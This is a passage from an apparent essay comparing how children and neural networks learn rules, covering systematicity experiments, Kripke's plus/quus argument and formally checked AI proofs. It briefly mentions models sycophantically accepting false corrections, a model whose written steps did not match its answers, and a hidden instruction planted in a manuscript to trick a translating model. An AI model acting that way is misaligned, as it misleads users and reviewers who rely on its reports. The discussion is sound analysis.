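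People seem to get some of their candidate rules from earlier learning. *Can We Distinguish Machine Learning from Human Learning?* (Bier, Kantor and colleagues, 2019) describes puzzles in which people had to say what distinguished the shapes on the left from those on the right. More than 95% solved a puzzle contrasting triangles with circles, and 76% solved one contrasting threes with fours. In another, only 36% noticed that the shapes on one side all narrowed in the middle. Bier and colleagues suggest that people do better when they already have a word for the answer. If so, learning a language gives people useful candidate rules for later tasks, much as pretraining does for a network. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Learning over Natural Language* (2023) uses this idea in a model of human learning in which every candidate rule is a phrase in ordinary language.

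### Allowing for how the examples were chosen

The size principle assumes that the examples are a random sample of the concept. In 2007, Fei Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether young children take this assumption into account when they learn a word. When a teacher pointed out three very similar objects and gave them the same invented name, children tended to apply the name only to objects of that narrow type. When the teacher named one object and the child picked two more, usually similar ones, children applied the name more broadly.

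The children saw much the same examples whether a teacher or the children themselves chose them, but the examples supported different conclusions. If the name covered a broad category, a teacher would be unlikely to choose three objects of one narrow type, but a child might well do so to be sure of getting them right. Standard training does not account for how examples were chosen unless an engineer builds that in, for instance by reweighting the examples.

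### What children bring to words and grammar

Children also tend to assume that objects with the same shape share a name. In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed two- and three-year-olds a small unfamiliar object, called it a "dax", and asked which other objects were daxes. The children mostly chose objects of the same shape, even when the size or material was different. This shape bias suits names such as "cup" and "chair" but can mislead a child about names that depend on material or function.

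Children's bias towards shape when extending names is at least partly learned. In a 2002 study, Smith and colleagues spent seven weeks teaching 17-month-olds names for four invented categories, each defined by shape. The children then used shape to extend names they had never heard, and outside the laboratory they learned object names faster than untrained children. Image networks trained on ImageNet acquire a bias towards texture instead, so learners can acquire different biases from different experience.

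Children's mistakes with verbs show that they go beyond the examples they hear. A child who has often heard "went" may still say "goed", which adults almost never say. In 1992 Gary Marcus and colleagues examined 11,521 past-tense forms of irregular verbs from the recorded speech of 83 children, and found that the median rate of these errors, called over-regularisations, was only 2.5%. Children often used a verb's correct form before they first got it wrong, so they had not simply failed to hear it. Marcus and colleagues argue that children apply the regular rule when they fail to retrieve the memorised exception in time. Other researchers have produced similar errors with neural networks that have no separate rule, so the errors alone don't show which mechanism children use.

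A preference for regular patterns can also protect a learner from noise. Jenny Singleton and Elissa Newport studied Simon, a deaf boy who learned American Sign Language almost entirely from his parents, who had started learning it in their teens and made frequent errors. By age seven, Simon used most of the grammatical forms that the researchers tested more consistently than his parents did, and about as well as children whose parents were native signers. He had learned the rule despite many wrong examples, as a neural network can when label noise is random. If his parents had always made the same error, he would have had no way to tell from their signing that it was an error.

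### Copying more than necessary

Children sometimes copy actions that serve no apparent purpose. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstration included poking a stick into a hole at the top, which did nothing to release the reward. When the box was transparent, making this visible, the chimpanzees tended to leave the step out, but the children usually still copied it.

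One explanation of such over-imitation is that children wrongly believe the unnecessary steps help produce the result. In 2007 Derek Lyons and colleagues trained children to point out unnecessary steps and told them not to copy any, but the children still copied unnecessary steps on new objects. The researchers concluded that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as causally necessary.

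Another explanation is that children think they are learning how one ought to do the task. Ben Kenward tested this in 2012 with 48 children aged three and five, who watched an adult's demonstration together with a puppet. When the puppet left out the unnecessary step, most of the children protested. Some protested even after the puppet had reached the goal, when they could see that the step had not been needed. A causal mistake alone does not easily explain this, though both explanations could be true of different children or tasks.

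Whether over-imitation is an error depends on the rule the adult intended to teach, and a single demonstration can fit more than one rule. If the adult meant to show how to get the reward, the child has learned an irrelevant detail. But if the demonstration was meant to teach a ceremony, in which the steps matter for their own sake, the child has learned correctly.

### Failing to test a rule

People can be poor at checking a rule once they have guessed it. In 1960 Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They proposed other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each one fitted. When they felt confident, they announced the rule. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". Only six students got it right on their first try, and 22 announced at least one wrong rule.

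A typical student guessed that the rule was "numbers that go up by two", proposed 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24, and heard "yes" each time. The actual rule was any numbers in increasing order. Every set that goes up by two also fits that rule, so these tests could not expose the mistake. Proposing 1, 2, 3 would have exposed it. An engineer who tests a bird classifier only on photographs from the same source as the training set has the same problem.

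The first guess was reasonable because three random increasing numbers seldom go up by two each time, so the size principle favours the narrower rule. But Wason had not picked his example at random. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that testing cases one expects to fit the rule often works well. For example, if someone guesses "even numbers" and the rule is "powers of two", asking about 6 reveals the error. The strategy fails in Wason's task because the true rule is broader than the guess.

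Fabi and Hagendorff (2022), in *Why we need biased AI*, defend human heuristics. A simple rule of thumb has more statistical bias than a complex method but less variance, so it can predict better when data are scarce or conditions are changing. They cite forecasts of infectious diseases as an example. The same heuristics cause errors when they don't suit the evidence. For instance, people judge an event to be common if examples come to mind easily, so heavy news coverage of plane crashes can make flying seem more dangerous than it is.

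### How much data, and what kind

Children learn a language from far fewer words than language models do. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, put a human learner's input at 10 million to 100 million words, whereas developers routinely train large models on trillions of tokens. Fifteen trillion tokens is over 100,000 times as much language as the higher estimate for a person. Fabi and Hagendorff cite a calculation that saying all of GPT-3's training tokens aloud, about a fiftieth of 15 trillion, would take 5,000 years of continuous speech.

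The BabyLM Challenge, held annually since 2023, measures what models can learn from at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter track. GPT-BERT, by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, won both tracks in 2024. Trained on 100 million words, it chose the grammatical sentence from a pair about 86% of the time. On a test of basic world knowledge, it scored below 60%, where guessing would score 50%. A model can therefore learn much of English grammar from roughly the amount of language a child hears, but it learns much less about the world, which children can also see and touch.

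Even this comparison favours the models, because many entrants trained their models on the same text many times, and those that used more computation tended to do better. In 2025 the organisers limited how many times models could train on the text. Giving models images has not closed the gap so far. In the 2024 track for text with images, no entry beat the organisers' baseline models.

Children also learn from a different kind of data. Bier and colleagues note that a network may learn about cats from still images, while a child sees cats move and can interact with them. By acting, a child can separate cues that always occur together in passive data. She can carry a toy duck from the bath to the lawn and see that it is still a duck. An engineer makes the same change when she replaces the backgrounds in a set of photographs.

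Adults also choose examples, correct mistakes and explain rules. *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026) proposes that people learn new tasks quickly from instructions because of an underlying inductive bias. Children ask for much of the help adults give. Michelle Chouinard analysed recordings of four young children talking with adults and counted over 100 questions an hour, about 70% of which sought information. A child who asks "Is that a dog?" about a fox gets a label for a case where the rules she is considering give different answers. During pretraining, a model can't ask for such labels and learns from whatever text it is given.

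### Learning invented instructions

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic, so anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". They held that neural networks did not explain this. Lake and Baroni responded in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) by testing both people and a network.

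The participants learned a small invented language in which phrases stand for rows of coloured circles. For example, "dax" might mean a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. Three other words are functions. "Dax fep" means three red circles, "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green, and "dax kiki lug" reverses the order to give blue, red. After seeing 14 examples, the 25 participants had to interpret 10 new phrases, such as "wif blicket dax kiki lug", which means blue, green, red, green. The examples stayed on the screen, so participants did not have to remember them.

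The network was a small transformer with about 1.4 million parameters. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 puzzles of this kind, each with its own language, so that it would learn how to work out a new language from the examples in its input. This approach is called meta-learning. The network's parameters stayed fixed during the test.

| Measure | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
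| Correct when the answer was longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that turned each word into one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Errors with the reversing word that kept the original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The errors suggest that people expect each word to have one meaning and the circles to follow the order of the words. Lake and Baroni checked this by asking 29 other people to guess the meanings of seven phrases without any examples. Of these people, 62.1% matched each word with one circle, 79.3% kept that order, and 93.1% gave every phrase a different meaning. These biases help with most of the language but lead to errors with the three function words.

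The close match in overall accuracy is less impressive because Lake and Baroni mixed human-like errors into the training answers at about the rate people made them. The figures in the table come from sampling the network's answers according to their probabilities. When the network always gave its most probable answer, it got every phrase right. The experiment shows that a standard network can learn to interpret new combinations and imitate human mistakes, but not that it would make those mistakes if it had learned the way people do.

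On SCAN, a benchmark of written commands, a standard network got 99.27% of cases wrong when it had to use a newly learned verb in combinations. Meta-learning reduced the error rate to 0.22%, but the network trained this way got every case wrong when SCAN required longer outputs than those in training.

### The critics' tests

Two months later, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2023), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity challenge still stands*, replied that the network's success depended on which meaning each invented word had. People learn about a fizzy drink just as easily whether it is called "pop" or "soda". In an expanded version of the paper, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) tested the network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers. They kept the original example phrases but used 100 new test phrases, trying each with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always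 right on 51 phrases, sometimes right on 24, and never right on 25.

In one of the failures, the network had to combine all three functions with a colour word that had appeared only by itself in the examples. It gave the intended answer in 46% of the versions, or 70% if one also accepts another way of grouping the words. It did so 62% of the time when the new colour was green, but only 16% when it was yellow. Lake suggested in private correspondence that the fixed order of the examples might be the cause. Shuffling them raised the overall figure from 46% to 64% and the figure for yellow from 16% to 41%. A learner who had grasped the rules would not depend on the order of the examples.

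The network also failed on rules slightly different from those in its training. It was trained on rules that produced between two and eight circles, and it could not learn to repeat something nine times, or just once. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any rules of length four, it could not reliably learn those either, although its training included both shorter and longer lengths.

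People were not tested on the new phrases. Participants in the original study got about a fifth of the answers wrong, so they would probably have made some mistakes on these too. It is much harder to believe that people who had learned to repeat something three and five times would fail to repeat it four times, or that they would have particular trouble with yellow. These failures are better evidence that models differ from people than the overall score is.

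Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, question how new the test languages were. Lake and Baroni held back 200 languages for validation, but 179 of these combined the same functions as some training language, apart from the choice of words and colours. The network might therefore have memorised the combinations. On the three hardest of these languages, it scored 41%, 52% and 54%, and in one it confused "twice" with "thrice". Judging by its name, the network they tested was the version trained to imitate human errors, so one would expect some mistakes, but not this many.

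The disagreement is partly about what the original challenge was. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically. They wanted an explanation of why no human mind understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" without also understanding "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". A mind that builds thoughts by putting separate parts into a structure can normally form both thoughts. A network might happen to learn both, but nothing in its design guarantees this. Goodale and Mascarenhas think that even perfect scores would leave that question open. This is a fair objection to the claim that Lake and Baroni explained human thought, but it does not affect Lake and Baroni's evidence about what networks can learn to do.

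Lake later took a more cautious position, in the 2025 paper with Griffiths and others. They accept that a gap in systematic behaviour remains but describe it as smaller than ever. They also argue that researchers should hold people and networks to the same standard, because people don't combine ideas perfectly either. For example, both people and language models are more likely to misjudge whether an argument is logically valid when its conclusion conflicts with what they know about the world. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) extends Lake and Baroni's training method to puzzles about shapes on a grid.

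### Recent comparisons on the same tasks

In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, the linguists Wilson and Frank (2026) gave people and models an invented verb, "blork". In training, people completed sentences of the form "The ___ has always blorked the ___" and learned from feedback that white things went in the first gap and red things in the second. They then completed passive sentences, such as "The ___ has always been blorked by the ___", without feedback.

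The training sentences fit two rules, "white things go in the first gap" and "white things do the blorking". The rules give the same answer for every active sentence but different answers for every passive one. People generally used the second rule. Their accuracy was slightly lower on passive sentences, but the statistical analysis gave strong evidence that sentence form made no difference. All six models did clearly worse on the passive sentences.

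The models could do the task when the nouns suggested a familiar verb. If people blorked drinks, "blork" could mean something like "sip", and the models extended it to the passive. They failed on sentences in which buildings blorked vehicles, although a few rarer verbs, such as "house", fit that pattern. Wilson and Frank conclude that the models' grammatical knowledge depends on particular words and meanings in a way that people's does not. The largest model had only 2.8 billion parameters, and the researchers fine-tuned the models on the sentences instead of explaining the task, so the result may not hold for leading models.

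Other comparisons are more favourable to language models. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports that language models predict how people infer logical rules from examples at least as well as the best earlier models, which search explicitly through candidate rules. However, a model can match people's answers on such a task without learning the way people do.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) separates two skills that such tasks usually combine: choosing which evidence to collect and drawing a conclusion from it. Forty-six people each played 100 games of between 2 and 15 rounds, and language models played a text version under the same instructions. When the models reasoned at length, they matched or exceeded people at drawing conclusions but remained worse at choosing evidence. Wason's students also had trouble choosing evidence,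 so human performance is not a very high standard for this skill.

### Asking, explaining and accepting correction

People and machine learning models differ in how much data they need and how many errors they make, but these are differences of degree and may shrink as models improve. A difference in kind seems more likely in what they can do besides fitting examples. Unlike an image classifier that learns to recognise birds by their backgrounds, a child can ask which rule is meant, explain her answer, and change her rule when someone tells her it is wrong.

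In conversation, current language models can ask what an ambiguous request means, give reasons for an answer, and revise it when the user points out a mistake. In this respect they are closer to people than to image classifiers, though they still differ from people in how reliably they do these things and how long the effects last.

Models' explanations can be unreliable. Qwen3-32B, for example, often gave correct sums that did not match the steps it had written out. People's explanations can also fail to match what they do. Bier and colleagues report that a large minority of people who can correctly define odd and even numbers still classify numbers such as 798 as odd. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but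 none of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them.

Children and language models differ more clearly in how they respond to correction. A child who says "goed" may ignore the first few corrections, but she eventually says "went" consistently. A language model usually accepts a correction at once and applies it for the rest of the conversation, but its parameters stay the same, so it may repeat the mistake in the next conversation unless the system has saved a note of the correction or the developer has retrained the model. A model may also be sycophantic and accept a false correction too readily. To learn well from correction, a system has to judge which corrections to accept and then apply them in later cases.

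## Whether imperfect learning rules out rule-following

Critics sometimes argue that the way machines learn prevents them from following rules. The argument has four steps:

1. A trained system learns from examples that are finite and often noisy or biased.
2. Many rules fit any such set of examples.
3. Therefore nothing fixes which rule the system has.
4. Therefore the system does not follow the intended rule.

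The premises about the examples are true. Correct labels for 900 of the bank's 1,024 possible loan forms are consistent with 2^124 different rules. But it doesn't follow that nothing fixes which rule the system has, because the outcome of training also depends on the architecture, the optimiser and the starting parameters. Two networks trained on the same files may therefore give different outputs for a retired jockey. Once training is over, though, each network's parameters determine its output for every input it can take, or the probability of each possible output if there is some randomness.

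The final step also has a gap, because a system may learn the intended rule even when the examples are consistent with several rules, as the network that learned modular addition did.

A critic who wants to keep the argument has to show that even all the facts about the finished system don't determine which rule it follows. Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains an argument of this kind, though it is about people.

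### Plus and quus

Suppose that Jones has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic replies that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Plus and quus agree on all 3,249 (57 × 57) pairs of whole numbers below 57, so Jones's whole record fits both. The sceptic accepts the arithmetic but asks what fact about Jones made her word "plus" stand for addition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, Kripke admits that the quus hypothesis is wild but points out that if it is false, some fact must make it false.

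Jones might say she learned a general procedure, which is to count out 68 marbles, add 57 more and count the heap. The sceptic answers that by "count" Jones may have meant "quount", which gives the usual result unless one of the two combined heaps had 57 marbles or more, in which case it gives 5. Any further instruction raises the same question about its words. A developer who writes the procedure for addition into a prompt faces the same regress, because a model could interpret those words in an unintended way.

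Another reply is that plus is simpler. The philosopher David Lewis held that adding is a more natural way of going on than quadding, which needs an extra "or", and that this makes addition the better candidate for what Jones means. Paul Boghossian objects that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both mathematical functions and the properties that figure in laws of nature. The length of the shortest program that computes a function might measure how natural the function is, but that length depends on the programming language, and quus would be shorter than plus in a language with quus built in. Simplicity does help to explain why training seldom produces anything like quus, but the sceptic is asking what makes 125 the right answer rather than a likely one.

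Kripke's argument does not depend on noisy labels or skewed samples. A flawless record of all 3,249 sums fits quus as well as it fits plus. If the argument works, it applies even to a learner with perfect data, so a critic who relies on it does not strengthen the case by pointing to defects in a training set.

### The appeal to dispositions

According to the most widely discussed reply, what Jones means depends on what she would say, including in cases she has never encountered. She means addition if she is disposed to give the sum, and she can have that disposition without ever being asked, just as a glass can be fragile without ever being dropped. This reply suits neural networks because their parameters determine what they would output. The reply faces three difficulties.

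One objection is that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for Jones to read in a lifetime, and a language model can take in only so much text at once. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only beyond those limits. Simon Blackburn answers that a glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although nobody could get it there intact, and that Jones's dispositions might likewise extend beyond her limits. Boghossian replies that the glass would be the same glass on Alpha Centauri, whereas Jones would need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she could also beat the world chess champion, but nobody would say she has that ability now.

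Some machines fit Blackburn's picture rather well. The networks that Papazov and colleagues trained read and write one symbol at a time on a grid, so the same network can work on a longer sum if it has a longer grid. Similarly, a person with pencil and paper can use the same method for longer sums, although her lifespan and the risk of losing her place limit how far she can go.

People and machines can also be disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is Smith, who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If her dispositions define what she means, she means a function that gives 28, and her answer is correct. Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, report that Google's calculator gave 0 for 999,999,999,999,999 minus 999,999,999,999,998 because of the way it stored large numbers. Everyone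 calls that an error, even though the calculator was disposed to give that answer.

Jared Warren tries to separate errors from meanings by looking only at normal conditions, in which Jones is not drunk, exhausted or unwell. He proposes that she means addition if, as she answers more questions in those conditions, the ratio of answers that aren't the sum to answers that are tends towards zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Jones could meet this test while meaning some quus-like function and constantly making mistakes in applying it. The proposal also fits trained networks poorly, since they don't get tired. If a network gives the wrong sum for a fixed 3% of questions, its ratio settles near 0.03, so it would not mean addition on Warren's test.

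The remaining difficulty is that a disposition concerns what Jones would answer, whereas the meaning of "plus" seems to bear on what she should answer. Some philosophers think that meaning something by a word creates obligations, while others accept only that some uses are correct and others incorrect. The difficulty arises even on the weaker view, because a full list of a network's outputs doesn't show which ones are correct.

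### Overfitting as a case of the problem of error

If the bank's system has overfitted and rejects every applicant with a double-barrelled surname, an engineer could describe it as applying the intended rule with some mistakes, or as applying a different rule, "approve creditworthy applicants unless they have a double-barrelled surname", with none. Both descriptions predict the same output for every form, so observing more of the system's behaviour cannot distinguish between them. The same is true of a classifier that identifies birds by their backgrounds.

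A similar problem affects the training data. Hannah Ginsborg has proposed that a person can go on in accordance with her earlier usage without first settling what she meant by it. Tana (2024), reviewing *Claudine Verheggen (ed.), Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, recounts an objection by Alexander Miller. One pupil has counted up in twos to 40 correctly, while another went "10, 12, 13, 14" on the way. Both ought to say 42 next. But the second pupil's record supports 42 only if 13 was a mistake, and calling it a mistake already assumes the rule. Label noise raises the same problem on a larger scale, because a label is wrong only by comparison with a rule that the examples do not supply.

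In practice, engineers avoid this difficulty because they already know which rule they intended. They can call the surname rule an error because they know surnames were not supposed to matter. This is a problem for the original objection, because anyone who complains that a system has learned the wrong rule assumes that some fact determines which rule was intended. She can't also rely on the claim that no fact determines any rule.

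### The same argument against people

Kripke's argument doesn't depend on whether the learner is a person or a machine. Boghossian notes that it relies on features of content, not of whatever has the content, so it should apply to anything that means or represents something. If the argument is sound and has no solution, mathematicians don't mean addition by "plus" either, a conclusion Kripke called "insane and intolerable". A critic who uses the argument only against machines has to find something that answers the sceptic for people and that machines lack.

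One candidate is a special kind of mental state. Kripke considered the suggestion that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state that cannot be explained in terms of anything else, but dismissed it as desperate because it left the nature of the state mysterious. Boghossian and others think he dismissed it too quickly. Perhaps people have such states and networks don't, but a critic would need grounds for saying so other than the finite and faulty evidence networks learn from, because people learn from such evidence too.

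Another candidate is guidance, but a network isn't disqualified merely because it doesn't consult a rule. One might think that Jones consults the rule and works out what it requires, while a network merely produces an output. Boghossian has shown that this picture leads to a regress, because working out what a rule requires is an inference, and making an inference is itself a case of following a rule, which would call for another inference, and so on. Crispin Wright concludes that in the most basic cases people are not really guided by anything. Miller replies that a person with the right training applies the rule directly, without an inference. On either view, basic rule-following in people does not consist in consulting a rule.

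Kripke's solution appeals to a community whose members correct one another. Some machines may well differ from people in lacking such a community, but this difference concerns how a system interacts with others, not the quality of its training data.

### No fact, or no way to tell

Kripke's sceptic grants Jones a perfect memory and full access to her own mind and behaviour, but claims that Jones still could not point to anything that made her mean plus. An engineer who wonders whether a network has learned to recognise ducks or lakes has an ordinary problem of evidence. She assumes there is an answer and wants to know what it is.

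Ginsborg thinks Kripke's argument begins with a lack of knowledge. On her reading, Jones can't justify the belief that she meant plus, so she doesn't know how she ought to use the word, and if nobody can know how they ought to use a word, nobody means anything. Miller replies that the argument needs no premise about knowledge, since Kripke held that even God could not find a fact that settles what Jones meant. Tana mostly sides with Miller. He objects that Ginsborg's version makes meaning depend on knowing which rule one is following, which ordinary speakers don't know. He suggests treating both readings as aspects of underdetermination, since Jones has no reason to prefer one hypothesis, and this may be because there is no fact to give her a reason.

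A doctor who can't tell which of two viruses a patient has doesn't conclude that the patient has neither. Similarly, an engineer who can't tell whether a classifier uses the bird or the background hasn't shown that it uses nothing in particular, or that it fails to use the bird. Noise and bias worsen the evidence about which rule a system has learned. A test set with the same bias as the training set can't distinguish the two rules, however large it is. These defects therefore support the claim that people often don't know which rule a system has learned, which is true but much weaker than the original conclusion that imperfect learning rules out rule-following.

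### Looking inside the network

Researchers can examine a trained network's internal workings as well as its behaviour, in a way they can't with Jones, and this sometimes settles which of two rules it has learned. Nanda and colleagues found that their network computed sums using trigonometry and no longer relied on stored answers. A network that added by a general method up to 57 and then answered 5 would need some mechanism for the switch, and in a small enough network a researcher could look for it.

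Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe what such evidence involves in larger models. Suppose a researcher thinks a model represents whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. She first trains a probe to read this from the model's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model might not use it. So she also removes the information and checks whether the model starts to produce verbs that don't agree with their subjects. Experiments of this kind have found that models do start to make these agreement errors.

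These methods can help with the problem of error. If a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, the researcher can check whether the probe reads "plural", change the activity to "singular", and see whether the model then writes a singular verb. If the probe reads "plural" and the change corrects the verb, she has evidence that the model mistook the subject for a plural and then applied the usual agreement rule rather than a different one.

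But this test works only if she already has a standard by which "plural" was the wrong reading. Millière and Buckner illustrate the point with a frog that snaps at flies and sometimes at bees. If the frog's internal signal stands for whatever causes it, then it stands for "fly or bee", and the frog never makes a mistake. "Fly or bee" is the counterpart of quus here. Probes and interventions can show what causes a state and what the state does, but not what it is supposed to stand for. Examining a network's workings can therefore answer many of the engineer's questions, but the sceptic can still ask what makes any mechanism's output correct.

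### What the designers intended

According to Millière and Buckner, theories of representation usually base the missing standard on function. A heart that stops has failed because its function is to pump blood. For an artificial system, the function might come from the designers' intentions or from the training process, which kept certain internal states because they helped with a task.

These two sources disagree exactly when the training data are biased. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise waterbirds by the water behind them. Training strengthened its response to water because that response lowered the loss. According to this history, the response's function is to detect water, which it does well. But the designers wanted the classifier to recognise waterbirds, so by their standard it makes an error whenever it labels a duck on grass as a landbird. The designers' intention is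 the more useful standard for a critic who wants to say that the system has gone wrong.

Kripke had discussed this idea using calculating machines. He observed that a machine can break down, and that whether it has done so depends partly on what its designer intended. People know the calculator's 0 was a mistake because they know what the designer intended. This doesn't answer the sceptic, who will ask what made the designer mean subtraction, but anyone willing to assume that people can mean things can use those meanings to define errors in machines.

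The designers' intention determines whether a system's output conforms to the intended rule, but not whether the system follows that rule. A thermometer that reads 20 degrees in a freezer is wrong because its maker intended it to show the actual temperature, yet nobody thinks that a thermometer follows a rule.

### What finite tests can establish

Barman and colleagues argue against relying on finite tests by applying Kripke's argument to language models. A model's training data correspond to Jones's past sums, and success on any finite set of new cases only adds to that finite record.

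They consider several replies. One is that training gives a model a disposition that covers new cases, but they answer that nobody can say whether it is a plus disposition or a quus one. They also argue that a statistical guarantee doesn't help, because it assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones. They accept that inductive bias can extend the range over which a model applies a rule, and that transformers can in principle carry out any computable procedure, but they deny that this shows models can learn to follow new rules in general. In their experiments, each aid supplied structure that the examples lacked, and models applied the rule over a wider range but still failed beyond it.

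The most technical reply concerns learning in the limit. In a simple example, a learner sees an endless list of numbers one at a time and has to decide whether all of them are positive. It starts by guessing "yes" and switches permanently to "no" if it meets a counterexample. Its answer changes at most once and is eventually right, although the learner can never tell that a "yes" is final. So a learner can arrive at a universal truth from finite evidence at each stage. Barman and colleagues respond that this argument assumes "positive" keeps the same meaning as the list grows, which is what the sceptic disputes.

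They also cite a proof that this kind of learning fails if the learner can change its mind only once and gives roughly equal probability to different cases outside its training range. The equal-probability condition resembles the uniform weighting in the no-free-lunch theorem and can be answered the same way. Trained networks don't treat all continuations alike, and some of Papazov's networks extended addition from three digits to 5,000 digits.

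The argument also applies to the tests of abstraction and recursion that Barman and colleagues propose as better measures, since those are finite too. They write that the plus/quus problem predicts a collapse on longer sums, but that prediction doesn't follow from Kripke's argument, because a record that fits both plus and quus is no reason to expect either. The collapse they observed is ordinary empirical evidence, independent of Kripke's argument, that particular models had not learned a general procedure for addition.

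### Whether models share mathematicians' concepts

Tanswell and Berg use the quus problem more narrowly. They assume that language models do not follow rules, and ask whether mathematicians could rely on proofs written by a model that had become extremely reliable. They argue that because a model learns from finitely many examples, it may have learned a concept that matches the human one in every case anyone has checked but differs elsewhere. For instance, it might treat 2 + 2 as 4 except on the 1,389th line of a proof, where it would give 5.

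In their view, past success therefore gives only probabilistic confidence. They compare it to the Miller-Rabin test for prime numbers. A non-prime passes each random round with probability at most 1/4, so it passes 20 rounds with probability below one in a trillion. A mathematician may be surer of this result than of a long proof by a colleague, but it still doesn't count as a proof that the number is prime. One proposed explanation is that an expert should be able to become convinced of a theorem from the steps of its proof alone, whereas the test also requires trust that someone chose the random numbers properly.

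Tanswell and Berg anticipate the reply that human colleagues might have deviant concepts too. They answer that their argument is targeted rather than sceptical. People share a biology and a culture, and long experience shows that their concepts rarely diverge in this way and are easy to correct when they do. Language models are more like an alien intelligence and already respond in strange and arbitrary ways.

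This is a reasonable way to break the parity, but it makes the argument depend on evidence that models behave erratically. Earlier in the paper, Tanswell and Berg refuse to rest their case on the unreliability of current models, because future developments could undermine such a case. Their answer to the parity reply has the same weakness, and the studies of mathematical ability that they discuss in detail mostly concern GPT-4 and earlier models. If models used mathematical terms as mathematicians do for years, that experience would count in the models' favour, as it does for people. The difference in biology and culture would still make deviance more likely to begin with, but enough evidence could outweigh it.

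Tanswell and Berg's second argument is that a model's unfamiliar concepts still matter when a mathematician reads the proof. They say that such checking makes the mathematician a "reverse centaur", the writer Cory Doctorow's term for a person who serves as backup to a machine that does the thinking. People are bad at watching for rare errors, and get worse as the errors get rarer. Mathematicians also check each other's work partly by looking at the overall idea and trusting that a competent author got the routine parts right. A model can get the routine parts wrong and still write in a confident professional style. This practical worry is about human attention, so it would apply even if models had exactly the right concepts.

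### Formally checked proofs

Software can do some of the checking. A proof assistant such as Lean takes proofs written in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. If a model used a deviant concept on line 1,389, that step would not follow from the definitions and the kernel would reject it.

Tanswell and Berg think that this only moves the problem, because a language model must first translate the ordinary proof into the formal language. The kernel may reject a proof because of a translation error, or accept a translation that makes the theorem trivial, adds an assumption or argues in a circle. A dishonest author could also hide an instruction in a manuscript to trick the translating model. Someone then has to inspect the formal proof, which brings back the reverse centaur.

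Recent results allow a test of these worries. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) presents ten results that each solve, or make substantial progress on, a long-standing open problem. According to the company's account, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people used it to turn them into manuscripts, and it then formalised each argument in Lean. Quartz (2026) reports that the manuscript is 249 pages long and that the formal proofs contain no uses of "sorry", which marks an unproved step in Lean.

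The model did the translating in this workflow, and Tanswell and Berg consider that the weakest link. But they overstate how much a person then has to check. To know that a theorem is true, a mathematician needs to confirm that its formal statement says what it should, that the definitions behind it are the usual ones, and that the proof uses no unwanted axioms. She doesn't need to read the proof itself. This still takes expertise, because definitions can be subtle and a count of zero for "sorry" doesn't show that they are right, but it is usually far less work than checking every step. With these checks, a hidden instruction to the translator can't do damage either, provided that the statement is right. Tanswell and Berg's concern about the informal manuscript is better founded, because its argument could still contain a mistake even if a formal proof shows that the theorem holds.

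Without formal proofs, the burden on human checkers is as heavy as they describe. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), on an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems, OpenAI acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Few fields have enough experts to closely read a steady flow of such proofs.

Long checked proofs would be strong evidence that a model uses its terms in the standard way, if it wrote them in one go. If each step had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a proof of 1,000 steps would come out right about once in 23,000 attempts. The evidence is weaker if the model can resubmit rejected steps until the kernel accepts them, because the kernel then removes the deviant uses. The public also sees only a selection of the results. Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI did not say in August how many problems the model had tried without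 success. Failed attempts don't make a checked proof less valid, but they matter when estimating how often the model reasons correctly.

The proofs show at least that a system with finite and imperfect training can produce very long chains of reasoning in which every step conforms to the rules of logic. Lean's kernel is also a finite machine with a finite record, so a sceptic could still ask what makes it follow those rules and not some quus-like variant. Mathematicians who accept proofs checked in Lean don't doubt them for that reason, and it would be arbitrary to do so only when a language model wrote the proof.

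### Descriptions that sound like limits

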